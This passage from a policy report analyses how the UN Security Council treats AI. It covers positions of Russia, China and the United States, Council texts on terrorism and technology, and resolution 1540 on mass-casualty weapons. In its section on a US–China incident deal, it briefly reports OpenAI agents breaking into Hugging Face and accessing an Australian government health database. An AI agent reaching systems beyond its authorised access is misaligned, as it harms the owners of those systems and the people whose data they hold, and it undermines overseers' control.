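Russia has also used the Assembly to advance its own proposals. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov as saying that the resolution passed despite Western opposition. If so, Russia went ahead without full agreement two months after Lepkin had said that dialogue must rest on consensus. The approval suggests that Russia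 can attract more support in the Assembly than in the Council.

### The objections applied to mass-casualty weapons

Resolution 1540 already made terrorists' access to mass-casualty weapons the Council's business, so the claim that AI has no organic link with the Council's work fails for these weapons. Russia co-sponsored the resolution in 2004, and all fifteen Council members voted for it, including Brazil, then an elected member.

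Russia's argument that scientific study should come first is stronger. The evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons is still mixed, and the Council would need to know which models and abilities are dangerous before it could write a sensible rule. But researchers can test whether a model helps someone complete a laboratory task, which is a much narrower question than how AI will affect international relations. The Council also adopted resolution 1540 without waiting for a terrorist nuclear attack. Uncertainty is a good reason for the Council to be cautious about what a rule says, but a poor reason for it to refuse to hear the evidence.

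Russia's argument that the Council would duplicate other bodies' work is weaker for biological and chemical weapons, because the forums it named in 2023 would not address most of the problem. In 2025 it added the UN Disarmament Commission, an Assembly body open to all members, which can discuss nuclear weapons but only makes recommendations. Polyanskiy admitted that these specialised bodies had not even agreed on terminology. He took this as a reason for the Council to wait, but it also means that the Council would have little finished work to duplicate.

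Russia's argument against supranational oversight is weaker for mass-casualty weapons than for AI in general, because governments already accept international inspection in that field. Russia let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verify the destruction of its declared chemical arsenal, completed in 2017. A Council rule on AI might not need inspectors. Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt and enforce their own laws, which is close to Lepkin's demand that controls be decided nationally. A similar resolution on AI would not meet his demand for inclusive negotiation, because the Council's fifteen members would set the obligation for every other state.

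The objection about who decides is the strongest. A Council rule on AI-aided biological weapons would bind 178 states that had no vote on it, and many of them would have to regulate laboratories, companies or software that they barely have the staff to inspect. Consulting them first, perhaps through an open debate or the Assembly's bodies, would answer part of Ghana's complaint. Leaving the matter entirely to the Assembly would give every state a vote, but would normally produce a recommendation that governments could ignore.

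The objection is even stronger for AI in nuclear command, where each permanent member could veto a rule on its own arsenal. In complaining about Western dominance, Russia overlooks that it and China have this veto too. The General Assembly can at least discuss the subject without the permanent members' permission, though it cannot make them change how they control their weapons.

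## The positions of China and the United States

China has suggested work for the Security Council to do on AI, whereas Russia, with which it often votes, has resisted a Council role. China's complaints have mostly concerned rules written by a few countries and American restrictions on technology.

The United States has become more wary of Council discussions of AI. President Joe Biden's administration wanted the Council to discuss when to act against the misuse of AI, but President Donald Trump's has warned that such discussions must not lead to global governance.

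The table gives each government's main point about who should deal with AI. A dash means that the table gives no statement.

| Meeting | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The UN should coordinate; the Council could study AI in conflicts | The Council should keep discussing when and how to act on misuse |
| December 2024 | A few countries should not decide how the world governs AI | Convened and chaired the meeting |
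| September 2025 | The Council's role is "indispensable"; the UN should be central | "Totally" rejects centralised control by international bodies |
| September 2026 | The UN should be the main channel for governing AI | Dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" |
| November 2026 | The UN should be the main channel for governing technology | – |

### China's proposals in 2023

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, told the Security Council's July 2023 meeting that misuse of AI by terrorists or extremists "will pose a significant threat to international peace and security", according to its verbatim record. The Council uses very similar words when it makes a finding under Article 39 of the Charter. Zhang clearly accepted that AI could be the Council's business, though he was probably not proposing such a finding. Later in the meeting, Russia called the connection between AI and international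 peace and security "somewhat artificial".

Both Zhang and Russia's representative said AI was at an early stage. Russia took this as a reason to leave the subject to experts elsewhere. Zhang wanted governments to start exploring guiding principles, set up ways to warn of risks, and test AI systems throughout their life cycles. He also said people must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He seems to have meant an emergency stop, not a halt to AI development.

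Zhang suggested that the Council "could conduct in-depth studies" of how AI is used in conflicts and what effect it has, and that it could add to the UN's tools for peace. This was a modest proposal, since studies are not binding. But he also took credit for China's 2021 Arria-formula meeting, which he said had brought technologies such as AI to the Council's attention for the first time. His claim suggests that China did not want to keep AI out of the Council.

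Zhang's harshest criticism was of "certain developed countries", which he accused of seeking "technological hegemony", building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' progress. He almost certainly meant the United States, which in October 2022 had restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models and of the equipment for making them. He was objecting to these export controls, which the Council had not imposed and was not discussing, rather than to the meeting itself.

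### China's position from 2024 to 2026

Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, continued in the same way. In October 2024 the Swiss foreign minister chaired a Council briefing on how scientific developments might affect peace and security. Fu called the experts' presentations "very inspiring" and said that new technology brought new challenges as well as opportunities (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2024).

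At the American meeting that December, Fu said that AI was not a pie for a small group to divide up, and that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs it. China Daily (2024) also quotes him as opposing "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", which he said undermined developing countries' right to use new technology on equal terms. Because the US secretary of state was due to chair it, the meeting gave Fu a prominent place to criticise American policy, and so gave China a practical reason to want such meetings to continue.

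China made its strongest statement in favour of a Council role in September 2025, when Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, called the Council's role in "advancing global AI governance and managing non-traditional security risks" indispensable. Chinese diplomats use "non-traditional security" for dangers such as terrorism and pandemics, as opposed to war between states. The United Nations transcript quoted here follows the English interpretation, so Ma's original wording may have been slightly different.

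Ma said the Council should explore uses of AI in peacekeeping and peacebuilding. He also said it should "give due regard" to misuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks and promote a joint response. This second task is close to the Council's existing work on keeping weapons from non-state actors, although Ma did not mention any weapon terrorists might seek.

He also attacked the practice of "erecting high fences around a small yard". Biden's officials had described their export policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few important technologies.

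By September 2026, Fu was arguing that such restrictions were themselves a security problem. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he warned that forcing countries to choose sides could split technical standards and make systems incompatible, creating serious risks for global security. He called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for a determined fight against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. On military AI, he wanted governments to avoid strategic misjudgement and an arms race, and to ensure that humans always make the final decision.

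In November Fu told the Council that governments should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security", as Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports. According to a longer Xinhua report in Chinese, Fu also said that technology had greatly shortened the time for gathering information and making decisions, and that the more urgent a situation was, the more time governments should leave for diplomacy. Pakistan had made this argument the year before.

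### The limit China puts on the Council

China has consistently favoured a larger role for the UN as a whole than for the Council. In 2023 Zhang supported the UN's "central coordinating role" in developing principles for AI, with all countries taking part. In 2025 Ma spoke of a "central role" for the UN, and in 2026 Fu called it the "main channel". All three wanted rules based on broad consensus, and Zhang and Fu also wanted developing countries to have more say. Both aims are hard to achieve in the Council because it has only fifteen members, five of them with vetoes.

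China has named narrower tasks for the Council itself, such as studying AI in conflicts, using it in peace operations and responding to terrorist misuse. This amounts to a division of labour in which the wider UN writes general rules and the Council deals with particular dangers. China has not presented this division as a formal limit, and Ma's phrase about "advancing global AI governance" would allow the Council to do more. Switzerland and France have said something similar about the Council and the Assembly.

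China has also built an AI organisation outside the UN's main bodies. In 2025 Ma mentioned China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation. A year later Fu told the Council that the World AI Cooperation Organization now existed in Shanghai, called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. China may see no conflict between this organisation and the UN's role as the main channel, but other governments could reasonably ask whether a body that China initiated and hosts will be as open as Fu promised.

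Technology controls will probably be the main obstacle to agreement on mass-casualty weapons. China voted for Resolution 1540, which requires states to control exports of materials that could help terrorists make these weapons. But if a similar resolution on AI restricted trade in chips or powerful models, China might see it as American export policy with the Council's approval. China has repeatedly defended every country's right to use technology peacefully, so it would probably bargain hard over which items to restrict.

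China supports open-source AI and also wants action against terrorist misuse, and these aims could conflict. In September 2026 Fu urged countries to encourage open-source AI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download. This gives poorer countries access to technology they could not afford to develop. But as with Meta's Llama, nobody could reliably withdraw a published model that turned out to help with biological weapons. China has not told the Council which aim should come first if they conflict.

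### The United States under Biden

In July 2023 the United States was more willing than China to talk about action. China had suggested studying AI in conflicts. The US representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, welcomed continued Council discussions on how to manage new technology, including "when and how to take action" when governments or non-state actors misused AI to undermine peace and security.

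DeLaurentis did not suggest an answer, and most of the measures he described were voluntary. An American standards institute had published risk guidelines that organisations could choose to follow, and the proposed declaration on military AI was political, not legally binding. Biden had also met the heads of leading AI companies in May to stress their responsibility for safety. DeLaurentis apparently had in mind action against those who misuse AI, and expected much less of those who develop it.

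DeLaurentis said that no UN member should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". China would probably veto a resolution based on that statement, because it regards censorship and policing as internal matters. China's support for a Council role therefore depends a good deal on what the Council would be asked to do.

The United States convened the December 2024 meeting, which showed that it still considered the Council a suitable place to discuss AI. It also worked through the General Assembly, which had adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI expertise. Both passed by consensus, so neither government blocked the other's text, even though they were arguing about chips at the time.

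### The change under Trump

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally" rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He said a good future would come from the freedom of citizens, the cooperation of statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations", not "bureaucratic management". He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest".

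Kratsios objected to international authority over AI. This objection applies more naturally to a new UN regulator than to the Council, where the United States has a veto. He accepted that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states. Russia argued later in the same debate that AI was outside the Council's mandate, but Kratsios did not make that argument.

He also promoted American products at the meeting. The United States wanted its AI to become the "global gold standard" and planned to export complete packages of AI technology to allies and trading partners. In countries that accept them, American companies and export rules could matter more than UN decisions. China's complaints about small groups of countries and its offer of an organisation in Shanghai are partly a response to this competition.

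A year later, at France's briefing, Kratsios told governments not to let their discussions of AI "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The word "drift" suggests he was worried that regular meetings and expert groups would gradually produce shared definitions that governments later treat as rules. International standards do sometimes develop this way, but avoiding the process completely would also mean giving up useful things, such as an agreed way to report harm caused by AI systems.

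Russia told the same meeting that states should decide on controls nationally, and the United States had moved closer to that view. The two countries still disagree about much else, including whether companies should have a voice.

Neither the United States nor China was among the four Council members that issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025. Slovenia initiated it as it left the Council, and France, Denmark and Greece supported it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The statement recognised AI's potential for peace and the risks of irresponsible use. Britain, which had called the first meeting on AI, was also absent, so not being among the four is weak evidence of a country's position.

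### Trump's proposal on biological weapons

Trump had sounded much more open to international cooperation when he addressed the General Assembly the day before Kratsios spoke to the Council in 2025. He said his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", and he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it.

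The offer was notable because in 2001, after more than six years of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention. It argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. China has long called for talks on a binding verification agreement to resume. Both governments have now said they want the ban verified, though not necessarily by the same means.

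Trump proposed using AI to check for weapons. Dario Amodei's 2026 proposal to the Council was about checking the AI models themselves, so a government could support either proposal without the other.

An AI verification system might compare what states declare about their laboratories with scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and flag discrepancies for experts. It would be much worse at working out the purpose of a laboratory's research, because vaccine and weapons research can involve the same organisms and equipment.

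False alarms would also be a serious problem, because illegal laboratories are presumably rare. Suppose there were 10,000 laboratories and five were working on weapons. A system that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others would raise about 105 alarms, of which 100 would be false. The alarms could still help inspectors decide where to look, but they would be a poor basis for accusing a government. China would be especially unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model it could not examine.

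The proposal also involves the Security Council, because Article VI of the convention lets a state that suspects another of breaking the ban complain to the Council, which can investigate. In 2022 Russia asked for an investigation into its allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. China was the only other member to vote for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Even with a better way to detect violations, a permanent member could still block an investigation of itself or a friendly state.

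Kratsios did not mention Trump's proposal in the Council the next day, even though the debate was about AI and security. The proposal is also absent from the American remarks from September 2026 that Shang (尚) and Tan (谭) report. If the administration is still pursuing the idea, it does not seem to be doing so in the Council.

The administration does take the danger seriously at home. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the government to evaluate whether frontier models could help people develop biological and other weapons, and for better screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. Kratsios praised the plan to the Council but left out the parts about biology. Other governments could adopt the same measures without direction from an international body.

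### The US–Chinese arrangement on AI incidents

The United States opposes global governance of AI but has been willing to deal directly with China. In October 2026 the Center on International Cooperation listed "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among recent developments in AI governance, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and UN processes. The deal fits Kratsios's earlier preference for "dealmaking and diplomacy".

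In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and on the day of the September briefing Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If an American agent broke into a Chinese government system, or a Chinese agent into an American one, officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack. Both governments would then have good reason to want a quick way to find out what had happened.

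The Center's description does not make clear whether the deal covers weapons. "Incidents" suggests accidents and break-ins, but the word could be stretched to include a fault in a military system or a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A broad limit on either country's weapons is unlikely, given the word "narrow".

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. The rules did not limit the size of either navy, but they made a collision less likely to turn into a crisis. A similarly narrow agreement on AI incidents could make a crisis between nuclear-armed rivals less likely, even if it never mentioned nuclear weapons, provided that each side believed the other's explanations.

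Such a deal could also affect what the rest of the UN does. At the September briefing, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast and accurate systems to report and classify AI incidents, and for secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about threats, according to Xinhua. If the two leading AI powers agreed on what counts as an incident, other governments might adopt their definition. Fu's objection to small groups making rules for everybody would then apply to an agreement that China had joined.

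### What remains open for agreement

The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarized the September briefing as the United States rejecting international controls and China calling for shared governance. This fairly describes their general positions, but the two countries are closer on some particular dangers.

Terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons looks like the most promising subject for agreement between China and the United States. China warned about terrorist misuse of AI in 2023, in 2025 and at both formal meetings in 2026. The United States raised misuse by non-state actors in 2023, and Trump's proposal shows that his administration is also concerned about biological weapons.

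China and the United States might also agree on how to carry out a rule. Zhang said in 2023 that countries should build AI governance systems that suit their own conditions, and Kratsios defended national sovereignty in 2025. Both would find it easier to accept a rule that set a common aim and left each government to write its own laws than to accept an international regulator.

The details would be harder to agree on. The United States would probably resist outside testing of its companies' most capable models, which contain valuable secrets. China would resist a text that gave the United States new grounds for withholding technology. Without shared tests, neither could be confident that the other was applying the rule properly. As a compromise, each government could test its own country's models by an agreed method and share only the results, although this would still require some trust.

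The two governments could ask the Council to endorse the principle, which their presidents accepted in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fu's September 2026 statement about keeping the final decision over military AI in human hands is consistent with this principle. Endorsing it would require no inspections or limits on technology, so it would avoid the main disputes between the two countries. Each country could still use AI in its warning systems.

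## What the Council has and has not adopted

As far as the public record shows, the Security Council has never adopted a resolution, presidential statement or press statement devoted to AI. It came closest in October 2024, with a presidential statement on scientific developments. It has written more about technology in its texts on terrorism and peacekeeping, but it has rarely connected new technology with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The clearest connection is a passage in a 2022 resolution, but the passage does not mention AI, and the Council adopted it before its first meeting on the subject.

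### What followed each meeting

Neither of the first two formal meetings on AI led to an adopted text. In August 2025, Security Council Report listed only three Council documents on AI: the records of the British meeting of July 2023 and the American meeting of December 2024, and the statement on science, which came from a different meeting.

Britain had not tried to negotiate a text in 2023. There is no sign that the United States tried in 2024 either.

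Korea's open debate in September 2025 followed the same pattern. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview published the day before, mentions no draft.

Security Council Report's *Status Update since our September Forecast* (2025) records what the Council did that month. Members adopted resolutions on sanctions in Sudan and on missing Kuwaitis, and rejected two drafts that would have kept or prolonged sanctions relief for Iran. For AI, the update gives only the dates, the chair and the briefers. Since it includes failed drafts, it would almost certainly have included any AI resolution that went to a vote. If Korea had proposed a presidential statement and dropped it in private, the update might not have mentioned it.

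Neither of the formal meetings in 2026 appears to have produced a text. A presidential statement at France's briefing in September would have needed the agreement of the United States, which warned at that meeting against a drift toward global governance. At the open debate in November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks, and independent oversight, Xinhua reports. But he presented the General Assembly's scientific panel and Global Dialogue as the means of doing so. He also warned, in part of a sentence, that AI could amplify risks in the life sciences.

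The Center on International Cooperation writes that the Council has "issued statements" on AI. That claim is accurate only if it refers to the 2024 statement on science or to texts on other subjects. Four members issued the joint statement of December 2025 in their own names, not on behalf of the Council.

The Council therefore seems to have no text on AI more because of a lack of attempts than because attempts have repeatedly failed. Estonia's attempt to secure a text on cybersecurity shows why a presidency might not try. After the Council's first open debate on that subject in June 2021, Estonia drafted a presidential statement and approached the other members one by one. According to Security Council Report, the draft expressed concern about malicious uses of digital technology, stressed responsible behaviour by states and noted that existing international law applied to their use of it.

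Members generally supported these aims but disagreed about the wording on international law. Some also feared that a Council text would interfere with negotiations in the General Assembly, and Estonia dropped the idea.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold that a cyber operation with serious enough effects can amount to an armed attack, which would allow the victim to use force in self-defence. Russia says governments have not agreed on this, and China wants them to treat the question with "prudence". A Council statement that international law applies could strengthen one side of this legal disagreement.

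### The 2024 statement on scientific developments

On 21 October 2024, the Council adopted a statement written by Switzerland. Security Council Report calls it the only text the Council has adopted on technology as a subject in its own right. Members held 23 meetings devoted to technology from 2016 to 2025, but nearly two-thirds were Arria-formula meetings, where members cannot adopt anything.

In the statement, the Council affirmed that scientific developments must be consistent with international law. It took note of the General Assembly's work and called attention to cooperation and the technology gap between countries. It also recognised that scientific fields are converging, with both promise and risk for peace and security. The passage closest to an operative one commits the Council to taking scientific advances into account more systematically.

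Security Council Report's summary of the statement does not mention AI or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. However, the sentence about convergence would fit AI and biology well. Security Council Report's own example of convergence is that AI can support useful biological research but may also help states and non-state actors obtain materials and information for biological weapons.

All fifteen members had to agree to the statement, including Russia, which told the Council less than a year later that it was hard to see how AI fitted its mandate. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a promise to follow science in general does not oblige anyone to hold a meeting on AI. That is probably one reason Russia could accept the statement.

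Switzerland and some other members sought practical follow-up, including analytical reports from the secretary-general, but did not get it. This was a significant loss because a regular report gives the Council a date to discuss a subject. Without one, the commitment depends on whether a later presidency chooses to act on it.

### Texts on terrorism

The Council has dealt with technology more consistently under counter-terrorism than under any other subject. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted resolution 1373, which called on states to exchange information on the "use of communication technologies by terrorist groups". The same paragraph lists the threat of terrorists possessing weapons of mass destruction as a separate item.

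Later resolutions covered online recruitment, drones and digital payments. Resolution 2341 of 2017, on protecting infrastructure from terrorists, was the only one to use the word "cybersecurity" as of Security Council Report's March 2026 study. In resolution 2617 of 2021, the Council referred to terrorists' use of "other emerging technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI.

The Counter-Terrorism Committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit, does much of the detailed work. In October 2022 the committee met in India and adopted the Delhi Declaration on terrorists' use of new and emerging technologies. That December the Council welcomed the declaration in a presidential statement and asked the committee to consider writing non-binding guiding principles, according to the Indian news site ThePrint.

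The committee adopted principles on drones in December 2023 and on financial technology in January 2025. It also planned principles on terrorists' use of the internet and other digital technology, but had not adopted them by March 2026. Security Council Report suggests this is because the subject is more politically sensitive, and because drones and finance already had well-developed international standards to build on. AI models have no comparable standards, so guidance on preventing terrorists from using them to make weapons would probably face the same difficulty.

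The committee's staff also follow terrorists' use of generative AI and deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings, and AI comes up in regular briefings. In August 2026, a UN official presenting the secretary-general's twenty-third report on the Islamic State group told the Council that terrorists were exploiting advances in AI, according to the United Nations (2026). The report was due anyway, so AI came up without anyone having to persuade a presidency to choose it as a theme.

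### The statement of 11 September 2026

The Council marked the twenty-fifth anniversary of the 2001 attacks with a meeting on terrorism and a presidential statement. Before the meeting, UN News wrote that briefers would focus on terrorists' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. It called the talks on the statement "reportedly tense" because members disagreed over references to specific groups and over new language on technology. It did not name the members that objected or the words they disputed.

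UN News seems to have been mistaken in calling the statement the Council's first on terrorism in five years. The Council adopted one in December 2022, and United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement* (2025) records another, in which the Council called terrorism one of the most serious threats to international peace and security.

Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) summarises the text that members agreed. The Council was deeply concerned about the growing use of "new technologies for terrorist purposes", particularly the internet and drones. It also recognised that new technology could help to counter terrorism. Xinhua's account does not mention AI or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

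However, the Prokerala news report *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes what it calls a Council press statement from the same day, on countering "terrorist use of new technologies, drones, satellites, social media, artificial intelligence". If the quotation is accurate, this is the most explicit reference to AI in any Council text described here.

One reason to doubt it is that Xinhua describes a presidential statement but reports no such passage. Another is that the quoted wording is unusually loose for a text that fifteen governments negotiated, and it includes the phrase "must adopt its response", presumably a mistake for "adapt". It reads more like a translation of a speech. Even if the Council did use these words, they do not mention mass-casualty weapons.

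### Peacekeeping and other subjects

In August 2021 India chaired a debate on technology in peacekeeping, and the Council adopted a presidential statement on the subject. Security Council Report still calls the Swiss text the only one on technology in its own right, evidently because it counts the 2021 statement as part of the Council's peacekeeping work.

More recent passages deal mostly with false information. In resolution 2686 of June 2023, on tolerance and peace, the Council expressed concern about violence fuelled by hate speech, misinformation and disinformation, including on social media. It has also told several peacekeeping missions to monitor or counter false claims that endanger civilians or UN staff.

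In some later mandates, negotiators replaced "misinformation and disinformation" with "false and falsified information". In November 2025, for example, the Council used the newer phrase in the mandate for its mission in Abyei, a territory that Sudan and South Sudan both claim. The phrase covers faked videos, whether or not they were made with AI. The passages that Security Council Report quotes do not mention AI or mass-casualty weapons.

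Speakers sometimes raise a technology that the Council then leaves out of the text it adopts. At a meeting in April 2021, several members warned that cyberattacks could cut off electricity, water and health care in wartime. The Council adopted a resolution on protecting such services at that meeting, but the resolution does not explicitly mention cyber operations.

### The passage on mass-casualty weapons

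The Council linked technology to mass-casualty weapons most clearly in resolution 2663, which extended the mandate of the committee overseeing resolution 1540. In it, the Council expressed grave concern that terrorists and other non-state actors might obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including by exploiting "advances in science, technology, and international commerce".

This describes AI-aided acquisition fairly well without naming it. But the Council adopted the resolution on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its members cannot have been responding to the chatbots that prompted the later meetings. The extension runs until November 2032.

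| Text | Subject | Words on technology | Mass-casualty weapons in that passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 (2001) | Terrorism | "use of communication technologies by terrorist groups" | Yes, but as a separate item |
| Resolution 2341 (2017) | Protecting infrastructure from terrorists | "cybersecurity" | No |
| Resolution 2617 (2021) | Mandate of the Counter-Terrorism Committee's staff | "other emerging technologies" | No |
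| Resolution 2663 (2022) | Mandate of the 1540 committee | "advances in science, technology, and international commerce" | Yes: nuclear, chemical and biological |
| Presidential statement, December 2022 | Terrorism | Welcomes the declaration on "New and Emerging Technologies" | No |
| Presidential statement, October 2024 | Scientific developments | Converging fields bring promise and risk | None reported |
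| Resolution 2802 (2025) | Peacekeeping in Abyei | "false and falsified information" | No |
| Presidential statement, September 2026 | Terrorism | "new technologies for terrorist purposes" | None reported |

### Why technology enters established subjects more easily

A text on AI alone raises the question of whether the Council should deal with AI at all. Nobody disputes that the Council should deal with terrorism, so it can mention terrorists' use of technology without reopening the argument about the General Assembly's role.

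It also helps that the mandates of peacekeeping missions and expert bodies expire, so members have to negotiate a new resolution if they want the work to continue. Adding a phrase about technology takes little extra effort, and a member that dislikes the phrase has to decide whether to hold up a peacekeeping mission over it or abstain. There is no AI mandate to renew and, as Security Council Report points out, there are no regular reports on AI.

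Counter-terrorism texts also treat technology mainly as a tool that terrorists use and police can use against them, so governments can support these texts while accepting few limits on their own armed forces. Estonia's draft was harder to agree on because it concerned the behaviour of states.

Council members worried that terrorists might use AI to make a pathogen could add a sentence about it to a text on terrorism or non-proliferation. They have no similar text for AI in nuclear command, because the Council has dealt with the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea but has no regular business concerning the permanent members' own arsenals.

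Reusing old wording makes negotiations easier as well. Diplomats call phrases that the Council has already adopted "agreed language", and a government that accepted a phrase last year has trouble explaining why it objects now. But this habit tends to preserve vague phrases. "New and emerging technologies" can cover drones, digital currencies and AI, and a government that reads it cannot tell which AI systems worry the Council or what to do about them.

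### Proposals for a standing body

At the first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested that the Council consider setting up a working group on AI for peace and security. The group would study near-term and long-term problems and advise members. Zeng argued that experts could work together more flexibly than governments.

The Council did not set up such a group. In 2026 the Center on International Cooperation listed five gaps in the Council's handling of AI, the first being that it still lacked structured access to technical expertise. The Center also judged that the permanent members did not agree enough to create a subsidiary body (a formal committee or working group).

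In March 2026, Security Council Report proposed an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which would keep attention on the subject and help members bring it into their existing work. Members have used informal expert groups for other subjects, including the protection of civilians since 2009. Such a group can start without a Council decision, so members cannot veto it, but it cannot adopt anything on the Council's behalf.

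This proposal succeeded quickly. UN News reported that a group with the recommended name first met on 18 November 2026. It is too early to tell whether the group will deal with mass-casualty weapons or mainly with subjects such as drones and disinformation.

The new group probably won't provide the independent scientific assessment that Zeng seems to have wanted. At the UN, an "expert" is often a diplomat who handles a particular subject for a member's mission. If the group works like earlier ones, diplomats will attend and scientists will only brief them. That could still help, since those diplomats negotiate the Council's texts.

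Security Council Report also recommended that the UN Secretariat keep a guide to agreed language on technology, and published a preliminary version with its study. Such a guide could help drafters find earlier wording, including the passage in resolution 2663.

It also recommended making fuller use of existing working methods when members cannot agree to a formal discussion. In March 2020 Estonia, Britain and the United States raised a cyberattack on Georgia in a closed session, under "any other business". Afterwards they told journalists that Russian military intelligence was responsible, which Russia denied. The session produced no formal outcome, but it shows how members could bring an AI incident to the Council at short notice.

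### Whether repeated debate creates norms

The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council is important for its debates as well as for what it adopts, because the debates establish AI as a peace and security issue, give governments a place to state their positions, and spread ideas such as "meaningful human control". The Center believes that repeating these ideas in the Council, together with General Assembly resolutions and the secretary-general's reports, makes some positions harder to defend and contributes to customary international law.

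Customary law is binding even without a treaty. It requires that states generally follow a practice and that they do so because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Speeches in the Council can be evidence of what governments believe, but a speech by the secretary-general or a company head does not count as the practice of a state.

The Center's legal argument is weak when applied to nuclear weapons. Guterres has repeatedly stated the principle of human control over nuclear use, but few governments have supported it in the Council. The clearest endorsements came from Sierra Leone and Guatemala, which have no nuclear weapons.

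Four permanent members have accepted the principle, all of them outside the Council. Three did so before the Council first met on AI, so its debates cannot have persuaded them. All four presented the principle as their policy rather than as a legal requirement.

A 1996 case at the International Court of Justice suggests how demanding the test is. The Court considered whether decades of General Assembly resolutions condemning nuclear weapons had helped to create a customary ban. It found that they fell short of showing the necessary *opinio juris* because many states had voted against them or abstained. The Assembly had at least adopted those resolutions, whereas the Council has adopted nothing on AI in nuclear command.

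Governments have had no common rule to repeat about AI and biological or chemical weapons, because the few members that raised the danger did not propose one. States have already banned these weapons by treaty, so any new norm would have to be narrower, such as a duty to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The clearest proposal at the 2026 briefing came from Dario Amodei, who does not represent a state.

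The Center has a better case on human control of military AI in general. By September 2026 both China and Russia had told the Council that humans must keep control, in one form or another, as several Western members had earlier. But speakers use "human control" to mean different things, so governments can all support the phrase without agreeing on a rule. At the same briefing, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for "meaningful human control" and, according to Xinhua, said that companies should build only systems they can show to be aligned, monitored and safe. Guterres uses similar words about decisions to kill in war.

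There is also some evidence that debate makes positions harder to defend. By 2025 Russia had stopped calling the link between AI and international security artificial, though it still objected to a Council role. The meetings may have contributed to this change, but AI's rapid progress over the same period could explain it just as well.

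## What a Council decision on AI and these weapons would require

The Council could build on Resolution 1540 if it wanted a binding rule on AI and mass-casualty weapons. The resolution already requires every state to keep these weapons from non-state actors, and most of its duties apply regardless of how a terrorist gets the necessary knowledge. But it sets no clear duties for AI models or rented computing power, and it does not govern how nuclear-armed states command their own weapons.

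### What resolution 1540 requires

At the start of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, members affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". Chatham House, a British research institute, explains that this finding allowed the Council to act under Chapter VII and lay down binding rules. The three main duties apply to all states, including those that have not joined the treaties on these weapons:

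- Under paragraph 1, a state may not give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, move or use such weapons.
- Under paragraph 2, it must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of these things, attempting them, or assisting or financing them.
- Under paragraph 3, it must control the materials involved. It has to account for them, guard them, police its borders and control exports, with penalties for breaking the export laws.

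Datan (2005) notes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that governments did not have to agree on who is a terrorist. Resolution 1540 applies to any "individual or entity" acting without a state's lawful authority, which is broad enough to include a company.

Punzi (2024) argues in *New technologies and AI* that the resolution seems to exclude dual-use technology, because its provisions refer only to things made specifically for proliferation. That is true of "means of delivery", which the resolution defines as unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver these weapons. The definition would cover a drone built to spray a pathogen but not an ordinary crop-spraying drone.

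However, the claim is wrong about "related materials". These include equipment and technology that "could be used" to design or produce a weapon, so a fermenter that can grow either a vaccine or anthrax may qualify. But the definition covers only items that appear in a relevant treaty or international arrangement, or on a national control list. An AI model that could help design a pathogen therefore falls outside it unless governments have listed the model or the technology it supplies.

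### The committee and its limits

A committee of all fifteen Council members oversees the resolution. The Council set it up for no more than two years but has repeatedly extended it, most recently until 30 November 2032. The committee collects reports from governments, matches requests for help with offers, and runs training, but it cannot punish a state that does too little.

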